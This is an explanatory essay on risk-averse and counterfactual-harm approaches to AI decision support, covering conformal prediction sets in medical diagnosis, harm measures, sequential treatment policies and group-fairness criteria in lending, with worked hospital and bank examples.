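A prediction set can help someone guard against bad outcomes in a one-off decision, even if she never picks a label from it. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) consider a doctor who sees an X-ray and has to choose what to do without knowing the true diagnosis. They score each combination of diagnosis and action as follows.

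| True diagnosis | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that the lungs are normal and a 10% chance of COVID-19. Taking no action has the highest average score, at 9.0, compared with 4.4 for ordering more tests. But if the prediction set contains both diagnoses, taking no action could score 0, while ordering more tests would score at least 4. A doctor following the cautious rule chooses the action with the highest worst-case score across the set, and so orders more tests.

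That worst score is a *certificate*, a level that the result should reach with probability at least 1 − α. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for someone who wants the highest average certificate, using this rule with a well-designed set works as well as knowing the full probabilities. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, builds such sets from any classifier and a batch of past cases. As long as new cases resemble the past ones, the guarantee holds even with a poor classifier, but the certificates will be low.

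In the X-ray experiment, maximising the average score led to no action for over 60% of patients with COVID-19. Risk-Averse Calibration reduced this to below 10% at α = 0.02, and the average score fell by less than 5%. In a film recommendation test, it cut recommendations of films that the user disliked by 75%, and the average score fell by 15%. With the scores used in the X-ray experiment, taking no action can have the highest average only if the classifier rates normal lungs as more likely than not. The classifier therefore misjudged most of the COVID-19 cases, and a better one would leave fewer errors for Risk-Averse Calibration to correct. The researchers also built the table of scores with help from AI, so it may not reflect what doctors or patients want.

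The guarantee has two gaps. It concerns value at risk, so it limits how often a result falls below its certificate but not how far below. It also holds only on average across patients. A system that treated 950 patients successfully without surgery and operated on 50 others, all with bad results, would still meet a 95% guarantee.

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* addresses the second gap by requiring the guarantee to hold separately among the patients who receive each action. This is difficult because changing the sets changes which patients receive which action. The algorithm uses a separate threshold for each action to handle this. The best sets of this kind always lead to a policy that meets the guarantee, but some other policy might meet it with higher certificates.

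On the same X-rays at α = 0.05, the new method was the only one compared that met the guarantee for every action. It also made fewer critical errors than the earlier methods, and its certificates were slightly lower than those of Risk-Averse Calibration. It chose quarantine for 2.72% of the test cases, while the earlier methods never chose it. The guarantee now applies to the people who receive a given treatment rather than those who have a given disease, so patients with COVID-19 could still make up most of the failures. It also doesn't protect any individual patient against the worst outcomes she could face.

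### Caution and scarce data

A hospital that uses CVaR alone can be too cautious. Suppose a fifth setting gave all 100 patients a score of 5.1. Its CVaR for the worst tenth would be 0.1 higher than that of medium sets, so the hospital would choose it and give up 230 points in total. The hospital can instead combine CVaR with the average. If each counts for half, medium sets score 6.2 and the uniform setting 5.1. Such blends belong to a family called *spectral risk measures*, and *Beyond CVaR* (2025) shows how to train policies for them. The hospital would have to choose the weights, which is the same difficulty it faced with penalties.

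The X-ray experiments also illustrate over-caution. At α = 0.05, the sets contained an average of 3.25 of the four diagnoses with Risk-Averse Calibration and 3.37 with the newer method, so they hardly narrowed the diagnosis. With the scores above, the cautious rule chooses quarantine only when COVID-19 is the sole diagnosis in the set, and more tests whenever the set contains two or more. Ordering tests for nearly everyone is safe in this table, but in a real hospital it could delay urgent treatment.

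The need for data is a more serious problem. The wildfire study ran 400 games per setting, so the worst tenth contains 40 games and the worst hundredth only four.

Researchers who study dead ends reply that learning what to avoid takes less data than learning what is best, as Killian told MIT News. A hospital can recognise a dangerous treatment without knowing the ideal one. Fatemi and colleagues also made full use of the deaths in their data by including the final steps of those patients' records in every training batch. Both points are reasonable, but their data included over 1,500 deaths, and a hospital testing a new system would hope to have very few.

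Prediction sets can work with less data. At α = 0.05, Risk-Averse Calibration needs at least 19 past cases before it can rule out any diagnosis, and at α = 0.01 it needs 99. A separate guarantee for each action requires more data, because each action needs its own cases. For an action as rare as quarantine in the X-ray test, a hospital would need roughly 700 past cases to expect 19 for that action, and about 3,600 to expect 99.

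## The case for leaving no one worse off than without the system

CVaR, like the average, does not depend on what would have happened to the same people without the system. In the 100-patient example, ten patients die with narrow sets whom an unaided doctor would have kept alive. The CVaR of narrow sets would be the same even if nobody could have saved those patients.

Many people would regard those ten deaths as worse than deaths that no doctor could have prevented. The doctor is trained to make this decision and would have made it correctly, but the system stopped her. She can't overrule the restriction, and the patients who died never agreed to take a risk to benefit the patients in A1. On this view, a system that restricts a competent professional should not turn her correct decisions into errors, however much it improves her other decisions.

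A hospital can always follow the rule that no one should be worse off than without the system, even when no setting of the system meets the hospital's limit on deaths. It can set the system to offer every option, which leaves the doctor to decide unaided.

### Looking back and looking forward

Under the *counterfactual comparative account*, a definition of this kind of harm that is widely accepted in philosophy, an action harms a person if she would have been better off had nobody taken it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this into a statistical measure. They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The expected results for 100 patients are as follows.

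| Result | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives, and would have lived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Lives, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Dies, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

Eighty patients survive with either treatment, so the two are equal under average reward, a limit on deaths and CVaR. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

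Their measure compares the utility (U) that a person received with what she would have received under a *default action*, such as no treatment:

$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}}\}\big]$$

Harm to a person is averaged over what could have happened to them under the default action, given what did happen. Swapping the actual and default utilities in the definition of harm gives the benefit. Across all patients, average benefit minus average harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Treatment 1 saves 30 lives and causes no deaths, while treatment 2 saves 40 and causes 10 deaths, so both have a net gain of 30 lives. Someone who maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm that brings an equal amount of extra benefit.

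Richens and colleagues make a system averse to harm by subtracting a multiple of the harm from the utility. They tried this on a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. Compared with the most effective dose, a somewhat lower one cut the expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%.

Penalising risk does not achieve the same thing. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an uncertain investment for Alice. It can multiply her stake, cancel the investment, or make an extra trade that adds $10 to her return whatever happens. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the extra trade, even though it can't leave Alice worse off, and if the assistant is cautious enough, it cancels the investment. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers her expected return.

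In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) reverse the comparison. Under the definition from Richens and colleagues, an analyst takes a case in which a doctor used the system and estimates whether the doctor would have done better alone. Under the 2024 definition, the analyst takes a case the doctor decided alone and estimates whether the doctor would have done worse with the system.

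The backward-looking and forward-looking definitions of harm give the same harm rate when averaged over the same population. This rate is the share of cases that the doctor would get right alone and wrong with the system. A hospital can start from records of unaided doctors if it uses the forward-looking definition, but it must first deploy the system, and perhaps harm some patients, to use the backward-looking one.

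### When a prediction set does harm

Prediction sets are already in medical use. Straitouri and colleagues point to a Google tool that offers doctors and nurses a set of possible skin conditions. In a study by Jain and colleagues, the tool improved about one in eight to ten diagnoses. The improvement rate alone doesn't show how many diagnoses would have been correct without the tool but were wrong with it.

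The forward-looking definition still depends on what the doctor would have chosen from the set, which nobody has observed. Straitouri and colleagues therefore assume that removing wrong answers never makes a question harder, which they call *counterfactual monotonicity*. Under this assumption, if the doctor would choose the correct label from one set, she would also choose it from any smaller set made by removing only wrong labels, with everything else held fixed.

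A doctor who decides alone is choosing from the full list of labels, so the assumption covers the comparison with an unaided doctor. Every case then falls into one of four types.

| Doctor alone | Correct label in the set? | Doctor with the set | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | Right, by the assumption | No |
| Right | No | Wrong, because she can't choose the correct label | Yes |
| Wrong | Yes | Right or wrong | No |
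| Wrong | No | Wrong | No |

Harm therefore occurs exactly when the doctor alone was right and the set omits the correct label:

$$h_\lambda = \mathbb{1}\{\hat y = y \;\text{ and }\; y \notin C_\lambda(x)\}$$

Here x is the scan, y is the correct label, ŷ is the doctor's own answer, and C_λ(x) is the prediction set at threshold λ. The expression equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A hospital can calculate it from past cases without showing anyone a prediction set.

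The formula also connects harm with coverage. Sets with 95% coverage omit the correct label in 5% of cases, so they cause harm in at most 5% of cases. If the doctors would have got only half of those cases right on their own, the figure is 2.5%. Straitouri and colleagues suggest that designers might reduce harm further by building sets that account for how similar the classifier's mistakes are to people's.

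No experiment can verify counterfactual monotonicity, because nobody can make the same decision afresh both with and without the set. The assumption could easily fail in some cases. For example, a doctor might see a rare disease on a short list, take its presence as a hint, and choose it over the correct diagnosis she would have given alone. Straitouri and colleagues advise caution about relying on the assumption when the stakes are high.

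They therefore also use a weaker assumption, *interventional monotonicity*, which is that for a given image and correct label, people are at least as likely to be right with a smaller set that contains the label as with a larger one. Researchers can test this by giving different people different sets. In the team's data, the assumption held as long as the images were not too easy. However, the team had too few answers for each image, so they had to group similar images to test it.

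The weaker assumption allows for people whom a set misleads, as long as it helps at least as many others. It gives a range for the harm rate instead of an exact figure:

- *Lower end:* the share of cases in which the doctor alone was right and the set omits the correct label. This part needs no assumption about behaviour, since nobody can choose a missing label.
- *Upper end:* the same share, plus the cases in which the doctor alone was wrong and the set contains the correct label. Harm can also occur when the set contains the correct label but the doctor picks another. By the assumption, she picks wrongly from such sets no more often than she would be wrong alone.

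Suppose doctors working alone get 77 of 100 scans right. The sets omit the correct label for 3 of those 77 scans and contain it for 20 of the other 23. The harm rate is 3% under the stronger assumption and between 3% and 23% under the weaker one.

### Conformal risk control

A hospital that can calculate harm from old cases can also choose a threshold that limits it. Straitouri and colleagues do this with *conformal risk control*, a method from Angelopoulos and colleagues that extends conformal prediction from coverage to other measures of loss. The highest harm rate the hospital will accept is α.

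1. The hospital collects n past cases, each with the scan, the correct label and the doctor's own answer.
2. For each threshold λ, it counts the cases k in which the doctor was right and the set omits the correct label.
3. It finds the smallest λ for which

$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha .$$

With 99 past cases and a 5% limit, k + 1 can be at most 5, so the sets may harm at most 4 of those cases.

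The extra 1 allows for the next patient, whom the method counts in advance as harmed. If the next patient comes from the same population as the earlier ones, they are equally likely to be any of the 100. At most 5 of the 100 count as harmed, so the next patient's chance of being one of them is at most 5%.

Raising λ only adds labels to a set, so under the stronger assumption it can't increase harm. Every threshold above the chosen one therefore also meets the limit, and the hospital can pick the most accurate of them. If the limit is 1% and the hospital has 99 past cases, it can only use a threshold that shows no harm in any of them. With fewer than 99, it would have to leave its doctors unaided.

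The guarantee holds on average over new patients and the batches of past cases the hospital might have drawn, so an unlucky batch can lead to a threshold that harms more than 5%. The hospital also needs to decide which doctors' answers to use in setting the threshold. Doctors who are more often right without the system have more correct answers to lose, so a threshold that is safe for the average doctor may harm too many of the best doctor's patients. With enough records, the hospital could calibrate a separate threshold for each doctor.

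Under the weaker assumption, the hospital has to control both parts of the upper end. Larger sets reduce one part because they omit fewer correct labels, but they increase the other because they contain the correct label in more of the cases that the doctor got wrong. The hospital splits α between the two parts, which leaves it with a range of thresholds that may be empty.

### Results with noisy photographs

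Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on answers from people who had given noisy photographs one of 16 labels, such as "bear" or "oven". One data set has 32,431 answers from 145 participants who worked alone. The other has 194,407 answers from 2,751 participants who had to choose from prediction sets. The team used a tenth of the images to choose thresholds and the rest to measure harm, and repeated this with 50 random splits.

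In both data sets, every threshold that restricted people's choice caused some harm. The thresholds the method permitted usually kept harm within the limit, but the method often rejected others that would have done so too. At a limit of 1%, the most accurate threshold caused too much harm to be permitted.

However, the conflict between accuracy and harm was mild. In a further test, the most accurate thresholds had a harm close to 1%, and the method allowed them more often when it was calibrated on more images. There was hardly any conflict on easier photographs.

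The accuracy figures for the 145 participants come from a statistical model, because these people never saw a prediction set. The larger data set, which records real choices from prediction sets, showed the same pattern, though real accuracy differed somewhat from the model's predictions.

All these harm figures depend on the stronger assumption. Under the weaker one, the range was often wide. For one classifier, on the noisiest photographs in the test, the upper bound was about 23% at every threshold, including the one at which every set lists all 16 labels and harm is impossible. The bound is 23% there only because participants working alone were wrong 23% of the time. A hospital that relied on this bound could not approve any restriction with a 5% limit on harm.

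Straitouri and colleagues add that their definition treats all errors as equally harmful, so missing a cancer would count the same as confusing two mild rashes. They also warn that a limit on average harm may hide large differences between demographic groups. If a group makes up a fifth of patients and suffers all the harm, an overall rate of 1% means a rate of 5% for that group. All the evidence comes from photographs of everyday objects, so they call for tests in real settings such as medical diagnosis.

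### Harm over a series of decisions

The formula for prediction sets does not apply to action sets. When a doctor labels a scan, her own answer can eventually be checked against the correct label, but a series of treatments has no such label. If a patient receives one drug, nobody learns how he would have done on another, and each choice changes his condition at the next decision.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026) study sequential decisions in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their opening example has four hypothetical patients who each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Giving everyone surgery both times earns the highest total outcome, 30, but each time it leaves two of the four patients worse off than medication would have, a harm rate of 1/2. Giving everyone surgery first and medication second lowers the total by one point, to 29, and halves the average harm rate to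 1/4.

Their method subtracts a penalty for harm from the outcome at every step:

$$R_t = Y_t - \beta \cdot \mathrm{HR}(X_t; A_t, a')$$

Here Y_t is the outcome at step t, and HR is the probability that, in state X_t, the chosen action A_t turns out worse than a reference action a′. The weight β sets how heavily harm counts. In the four-patient example, any β above 0.5 makes the second plan better than the first.

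The algorithm has two stages. The first uses recorded data to estimate the average and spread of outcomes for each action in each state. It then calculates the probability of harm from these estimates and an assumed correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two actions, and deducts the penalty from each recorded outcome. In the second stage, fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm, learns a policy from the adjusted records. Since only the recorded outcomes change, designers could use other learning algorithms in this stage. Li and colleagues also show that for each β, there is a cap on total harm that leads to the same policy.

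The method was tested on HIV treatment data for 8,916 synthetic patients, each followed for 60 months. A computer generated their records to resemble real ones. The ranges below cover three assumptions about the correlation.

| Penalty β | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.06 | 0.268 |
| 3 | 5.32–5.70 | 0.122–0.130 |
| 5 | 5.09–5.25 | 0.081–0.113 |
| 7 | 4.90–5.10 | 0.065–0.077 |

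At β = 7, harm falls by 71% to 76%, but the average outcome also falls substantially, by 16% to 19%. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe this as a reduction in harm of about 70% at a comparable level of outcome. The reported harm rate without a penalty is 0.268 under all three correlations, although their formula for harm depends on the correlation. The figures are therefore a weak check on how much the assumed correlation matters.

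A larger penalty doesn't always make the system safer. In one simulation, raising the penalty parameter β from 0.5 to 0.9 left average harm at 0.043 but cut the discounted outcome from 1.71 to 0.98, below the 1.55 that choosing actions at random would have achieved.

Two features of the method fit decision support poorly. The experiments measure harm against one fixed action, and by that standard the treatments in the HIV records were harmful 38% of the time. A hospital would want to compare the system with what its own doctors would have done. Li and colleagues define a version that replaces the fixed action with a reference policy, which could be a model of the hospital's unaided doctors. The method also assesses harm one step at a time, so a painful operation can count as harm on the day even if the patient is much better off a year later.

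### The benefit that a no-harm rule gives up

In the invented hospital, narrow sets leave 20 patients worse off than an unaided doctor would, medium sets leave 10 worse off, and wide sets leave none worse off. With a penalty of p points for each harmed patient, the totals are 750 − 20p, 740 − 10p and 650 respectively.

| Penalty per harmed patient | Narrow sets | Medium sets | Wide sets | Hospital's choice |
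|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 740 | 650 | Narrow |
| 2 | 710 | 720 | 650 | Medium |
| 8 | 590 | 660 | 650 | Medium |
| 10 | 550 | 640 | 650 | Wide |

The hospital switches to medium sets once the penalty exceeds 1 and to wide sets once it exceeds 9. A strict rule that nobody may end up worse off also leads to wide sets.

Few people would object to the move from narrow to medium sets, which saves ten lives. The move from medium to wide sets is much harder to defend. It spares the ten patients in A2 a loss of one point each, but the 80 patients in A1 and B1 each score one point less than they would with medium sets, and the ten in B2 score two points less. The B2 patients then score only 4, while the A2 patients would have scored 5 with medium sets. The hospital therefore prevents a small loss to some patients by withholding a larger gain from patients in a worse condition.

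This happens because the rule counts harm done but not benefits missed. Penalising the size of each loss instead of the number of people who lose doesn't help. The hospital would then abandon narrow sets sooner, at 0.25 per point lost, because deaths would weigh more, but it would still switch to wide sets at 9.

Defenders can reply that doctors have a stronger duty not to injure a patient than to help one, and that a patient who misses an improvement has lost nothing she would have had without the system. This common view is easier to accept for an operation on one patient than for a setting that affects everyone in the hospital. A more practical reply is to ignore small losses. If only losses of more than one point count as harm, medium sets harm nobody, but narrow sets still harm the ten patients in B2.

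### Worse off than what?

The result also depends on the baseline, so a strict no-harm rule can force two hospitals with identical patients and doctors to keep opposite policies. Suppose a second hospital has used medium sets for years and treats them as its baseline. Switching them off would leave 90 of its 100 patients worse off, so the rule would forbid it. The same rule would stop the first hospital from introducing medium sets, because ten patients would lose a point.

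Richens and colleagues let the baseline vary with the question, and suggest a placebo when measuring the harm from a medicine and standard clinical practice when measuring the harm from negligence. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead bases its definition on a default level of utility. If the hospital set that level at a score of 5, medium sets would harm nobody, because no patient would score below it. Wide sets could then count as harming the ten B2 patients, who stay at 4 when medium sets would have brought them to 6. Richens and colleagues object that this definition sometimes labels harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute for complex models.

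For decision support, the natural baseline is what professionals decide unaided, since that is the care patients would get without the system. But if doctors lose skill after years of relying on the system, measuring the baseline again will make the same system look less harmful.

### Should it matter who would have lived?

Some statisticians reject counterfactual harm as a basis for treatment decisions. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) contrast it with *interventionist harm*. Under the interventionist definition, a treatment harms a patient if people with the same relevant characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. An ideal randomised trial can measure interventionist harm, but such a trial generally can't show how many individuals a treatment saved and how many it killed.

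Sarvet and Stensrud's criticism centres on how to weigh the deaths a treatment causes against the deaths it prevents. A treatment changes the number of deaths by the number of patients it kills minus the number it saves. If killing a patient counts the same as failing to save one, a hospital can decide from average death rates alone. Counterfactual harm changes the decision only if killing counts for more. Some researchers interpret "first, do no harm" to mean that it does. But Sarvet and Stensrud point out that withholding a treatment from someone it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to someone it would save.

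They add that doctors do not follow the stricter reading in practice. When two treatments do equally well on average, doctors accept both as proper care, even though some patients would have done better on the one they didn't get.

The extra weight can lead to more deaths. Suppose researchers improve treatment 2 so that it cures 82% of patients. In every 100 patients, 18 now die, compared with 20 under treatment 1, but nine of the 18 would have lived untreated. If the hospital counts each of those nine as 1.25 deaths, treatment 2 scores 20.25 and the hospital chooses treatment 1, so two more patients die. A patient can't know whether she is someone the treatment would kill or someone it would save. She can only compare an 82% chance of living with an 80% chance, so treatment 2 is the sensible choice.

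Richens and colleagues would reply that people care about why an outcome happened as well as what happened, and that an objective can reasonably reflect this. A hospital could also use harm only to break ties, which would not lower the average number of lives saved. In the original example, it would choose treatment 1 when both treatments save 80 patients. Even this modest rule requires counterfactuals. Richens and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that a system whose objective depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome will break the rule after some changes in the environment, by choosing an action that does more harm than an alternative with an equal or better average.

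The two sides may disagree less than it seems. The causal-inference researchers Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl objected that the critique would remove counterfactual reasoning from decisions about harm. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) call this a misreading in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, and argue that people who accept counterfactuals and people who reject them will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

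Part of the criticism also does not apply to prediction sets. Sarvet and Stensrud note that a trial can identify individual harm when the result of one option is certain. When a prediction set omits the correct label, the doctor's answer is certain to be wrong. A hospital can therefore count these cases from its records without guessing who would have fared differently. This does not work for action sets, because a patient may recover even when the set omits the best treatment, and an unaided doctor might not have chosen that treatment anyway.

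## The case for fairness between groups: equal results or priority for the worst off

A no-harm rule compares how each patient does with how she would have done in an unaided doctor's care, but it doesn't compare patients with one another. In the invented hospital, wide sets harm nobody, but they give an extra point to each of the 70 patients in block A1 and nothing to anyone in group B, which was already doing worse. A hospital could follow the no-harm rule for years while one group fell further behind.

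People who object to this disagree about the remedy. Some want to limit the difference between the groups' results. Others care how well the worse-off group does and see nothing wrong with the difference itself. Both camps would reject narrow sets, which kill half the patients in group B. They disagree when a system could help one group without affecting the other.

### What the groups should have in common

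Most definitions of group fairness began with one-off decisions such as loans. Four of them matter here.

- *Demographic parity*: the system selects the same share of each group, for example by approving loans for 40% of men and 40% of women.
- *Equal opportunity*: among the people who would succeed if selected, the system selects the same share of each group.
- *Equalised odds*: equal opportunity holds, and the system also selects the same share of each group among the people who would fail.
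- *Equal average return*: the average cumulative reward is the same for each group.

"Demographic parity" can refer either to how many people a system selects or to how well they do afterwards. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) uses it in the second sense, to mean similar average returns across groups. The same paper notes that removing group membership from the data does little to make decisions fair.

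These criteria can conflict when groups have different *base rates*, such as the share of people who need a treatment or would repay a loan. Suppose a system flags patients for urgent treatment, which half of group A but only a fifth of group B needs. In both groups, the system flags 80% of the patients who need treatment and 20% of those who don't, so it meets equalised odds.

| Per 100 patients | Group A | Group B |
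|---|---|---|
| Need treatment | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and need it | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged and do not need it | 10 | 16 |
| Share of patients flagged | 50% | 32% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 50% |

The system breaks demographic parity, because it flags 50% of group A and 32% of group B. Its flags are also correct more often in group A (80%) than in group B (50%). To reach 80% in group B, the designers could cut the unnecessary flags there from 16 to 4, but the system would then wrongly flag 5% of healthy patients in group B and 20% in group A, which breaks equalised odds. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, credit Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and Alexandra Chouldechova with pointing out this kind of tension. Better prediction would ease it, but even a perfect system would break demographic parity, because it would flag 50% of group A and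 20% of group B.

A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of equality it wants. Equal average return fits a series of decisions most naturally, because it uses the quantity the designers already measure.

### A limit on the gap

Write J_A and J_B for the average cumulative reward in each group under a policy π, J for the average across everyone, and d for the largest gap the hospital will accept. The problem is then

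$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big|J_A(\pi) - J_B(\pi)\big| \le d .$$

Limiting the absolute value of the gap sets two limits, one for each group that might fall behind. Both apply to expected sums, so the multiplier methods for safety limits work here too. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets up the problem this way for several tasks at once and trains a separate policy for each group. A group's cost is its reward with the sign reversed, so capping the cost sets a minimum for the group's return, equal to the other group's return minus the permitted gap.

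In an action-set system, the designers would choose the ε with the highest average reward among those that keep the gap between groups within d. The bound on how fast average reward changes with ε seems to apply within each group separately. If so, the gap can change at most twice as fast as the bound allows for one group, and the same kind of search could work.

In the invented hospital, the choice depends on the ceiling as follows.

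| Largest gap allowed | Hospital's choice | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points or more | Narrow sets | 10 |
| At least 1.125 but under 5 | Medium sets | 0 |
| At least 1 but under 1.125 | Unaided doctors | 0 |
| Under 1 | No setting qualifies | – |

A ceiling works well across most of this range, so the hospital doesn't need to choose it precisely. It works poorly only when it is very tight.

### Fairness at each step and fairness over time

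A limit on the gap between groups' total benefits does not control when each group benefits. Suppose a specialist spends Monday on ward A and Tuesday on ward B. The gap in care is large on each day but zero over the two days. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) imposes a stricter requirement, a fairness condition at every time step, while maximising the total reward. Applied daily, such a rule would require the specialist to divide each day between the wards, even if she lost an hour walking between them.

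A limit on totals allows the more efficient timetable, but it would also allow her to spend the whole first year with group A and the second with group B. Some patients in group B would die before the second year began. Temporary unfairness may also break discrimination law, as Lee and colleagues warn.

Equal decisions at every step don't guarantee equal total outcomes. If one group starts out sicker, treating the same share of each group in the same way can leave that group with worse total outcomes. Sometimes equal decisions even make the disadvantaged group worse off than it was before.

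### How equal lending can hurt borrowers

Liu and colleagues studied this problem in lending. A loan usually helps the borrower, but a borrower who defaults gets a worse credit score and finds the next loan harder to get.

In a hypothetical example, a bank earns 1 unit when a borrower repays and loses 4 when one defaults, so it breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. Repayment raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, so a loan raises their score on average if their chance of repaying is above 67%. The bank has 700 applicants from a majority group and 200 from a minority group.

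| Chance of repaying | Majority applicants | Minority applicants | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected change in credit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 420 | 20 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 70% | 140 | 40 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 50% | 140 | 140 | −1.5 | −37.5 |

The bank can maximise its profit with no fairness rule, subject to demographic parity, or subject to equal opportunity. The final column below shows the average change in score across all 200 minority applicants, assuming that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged.

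| Rule | Majority loans | Minority loans | Bank's profit | Minority's average score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 420 | 20 | 220 | +5.25 |
| Demographic parity | 420 | 120 | 110 | −4.5 |
| Equal opportunity | about 241 | 60 | about 110 | +6.75 |
| Best minority result at a small cost | 420 | 60 | 200 | +6.75 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to 60% of the majority and 10% of the minority. Demographic parity requires equal lending rates, and the majority is so much larger that the bank prefers to raise the minority's rate to 60% rather than lower the majority's. It then lends to 60 people who are as likely to default as to repay, and the minority's average score falls.

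Equal opportunity avoids that harm. In each group, about 40% of the people who would repay now get a loan. But the bank achieves this partly by refusing about 179 majority applicants who would otherwise have received one. Lending to more minority applicants instead would have cost the bank more.

The last row follows an alternative that Liu and colleagues propose. The bank accepts a limited loss of profit and, within that limit, raises the minority's average score as far as possible. Here it gives up 20 units of profit to lend to the 40 minority applicants with a 70% chance of repaying, and the majority loses nothing. This is the best rule in the table for borrowers, but it requires an accurate forecast of how a loan will affect each person.

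Liu and colleagues ran similar comparisons on a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with the same assumed score changes of +75 and −150. Demographic parity lowered the average score of Black applicants when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when the ratio was ten to one, because the bank was then more selective with everyone and parity required fewer risky loans. Equal opportunity lowered neither group's average score at either ratio, though the researchers prove that it can do harm in other populations where demographic parity helps.

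They also found that both criteria are more likely to help if the bank underestimates how many minority applicants would repay, because some of the extra loans then go to people who were already good risks. A bank that used to turn a group away has good reason to suspect that it is making this mistake.

### When the applicants return

Liu and colleagues studied how one round of loans affects borrowers. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines what happens to the bank when the same people apply again. It compares two ways of adding fairness to the bank's objective. One penalises the difference between the groups' rejection rates, and the other penalises the higher of the two rates. The paper calls the first egalitarian and the second Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls.

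In their model, a fairer policy can also benefit the bank. Lending to an applicant just below the break-even point costs the bank very little today. If she repays, she comes back with a higher score and is a more profitable customer. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a bank with the Rawlsian objective should never give fairness only a tiny weight, because some larger weight would leave both sides at least as well off after one round, and at least one side better off.

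The test used US credit scores, and a refusal lowered an applicant's score by 50 points. The weight on fairness ranged from 0 to 1.

| Score gained by repaying | Fairness weights below this were a mistake | Cut-off score for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. The cut-off for white applicants was the same in all three cases.

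These results rest on assumed score changes and a single return visit, so they show what is possible but are weak evidence about real banks. In another simulation, the researchers assumed that repaying never raised a score and defaulting lowered it by 150, so a loan could never improve a borrower's score. As the bank gave more weight to fairness, the creditworthiness of Black applicants fell. Yet the bank's decisions became more accurate, because more of the people it later refused really were bad risks by then. A bank that looked only at its accuracy and rejection rates would have counted this as progress.

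### The outcomes nobody observes

The lending table lists every applicant's chance of repaying, which no real bank knows. Lee and colleagues group what a decision-maker may be unsure about into six kinds.

| Kind of uncertainty | The question for a bank |
|---|---|
| Desired state | How much of the existing inequality should we correct? |
| Representation | How far do our records differ from the people who might apply? |
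| Measurement | Do our data measure what we want to know? |
| Model | How close is our model to the best one? |
| Prediction | How sure are we about this applicant? |
| Feedback | Would the people we refused have repaid? |

Collecting more data can reduce most of these, but not the last one, because a refused applicant never has the chance to repay that loan. These missing outcomes can badly distort a measured gap. In the invented bank with no fairness rule, 378 of the 546 majority applicants who would repay get loans (69%), compared with 18 of the 116 minority applicants who would repay (16%). The true equal-opportunity gap is therefore 54 percentage points.

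But if the bank assumes that everyone it refused would have defaulted, it will conclude that every good applicant in both groups got a loan and that the gap is zero. Lee and colleagues warn against this assumption because it hurts marginalised groups most. Demographic parity doesn't have this problem, since the bank can count approvals without knowing who would repay. That may help explain its appeal, even though it can harm borrowers.

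Lee and colleagues simulated ten quarters of lending in which a bank filled in missing outcomes by lending to some doubtful applicants. Several ways of choosing these applicants performed similarly. A different method scores the bank on refused applicants as well as accepted ones, using the model's own predictions for those refused. This method reduced the disparities most when the recorded repayments were biased, at little or no cost in profit.

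Those predictions can be wrong in the cases that matter. The printed training formula also rewards refusing applicants who are likely to repay, the opposite of the paper's definition of utility. The result therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### The levelling-down objection

A hospital that aimed only to minimise the gap would leave its doctors unaided, because the gap is then 1.0, compared with 1.875 for wide sets. But 70 patients do better with wide sets and nobody does worse, so rejecting them would take a benefit from those 70 without helping anyone else. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the *levelling-down objection* in a 1991 lecture.

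The problem gets worse if the hospital can choose a different setting for each group. Medium sets are best for group B, with an average of 6.5, and narrow sets are best for group A, with an average of 8.5, so the gap is 2 points. If the hospital allows a gap of only 0.5, its best option is to keep medium sets for group B and switch group A to wide sets. Group A's average then falls to 6.875 and the overall average falls from 8.1 to 6.8, while group B's average stays at 6.5.

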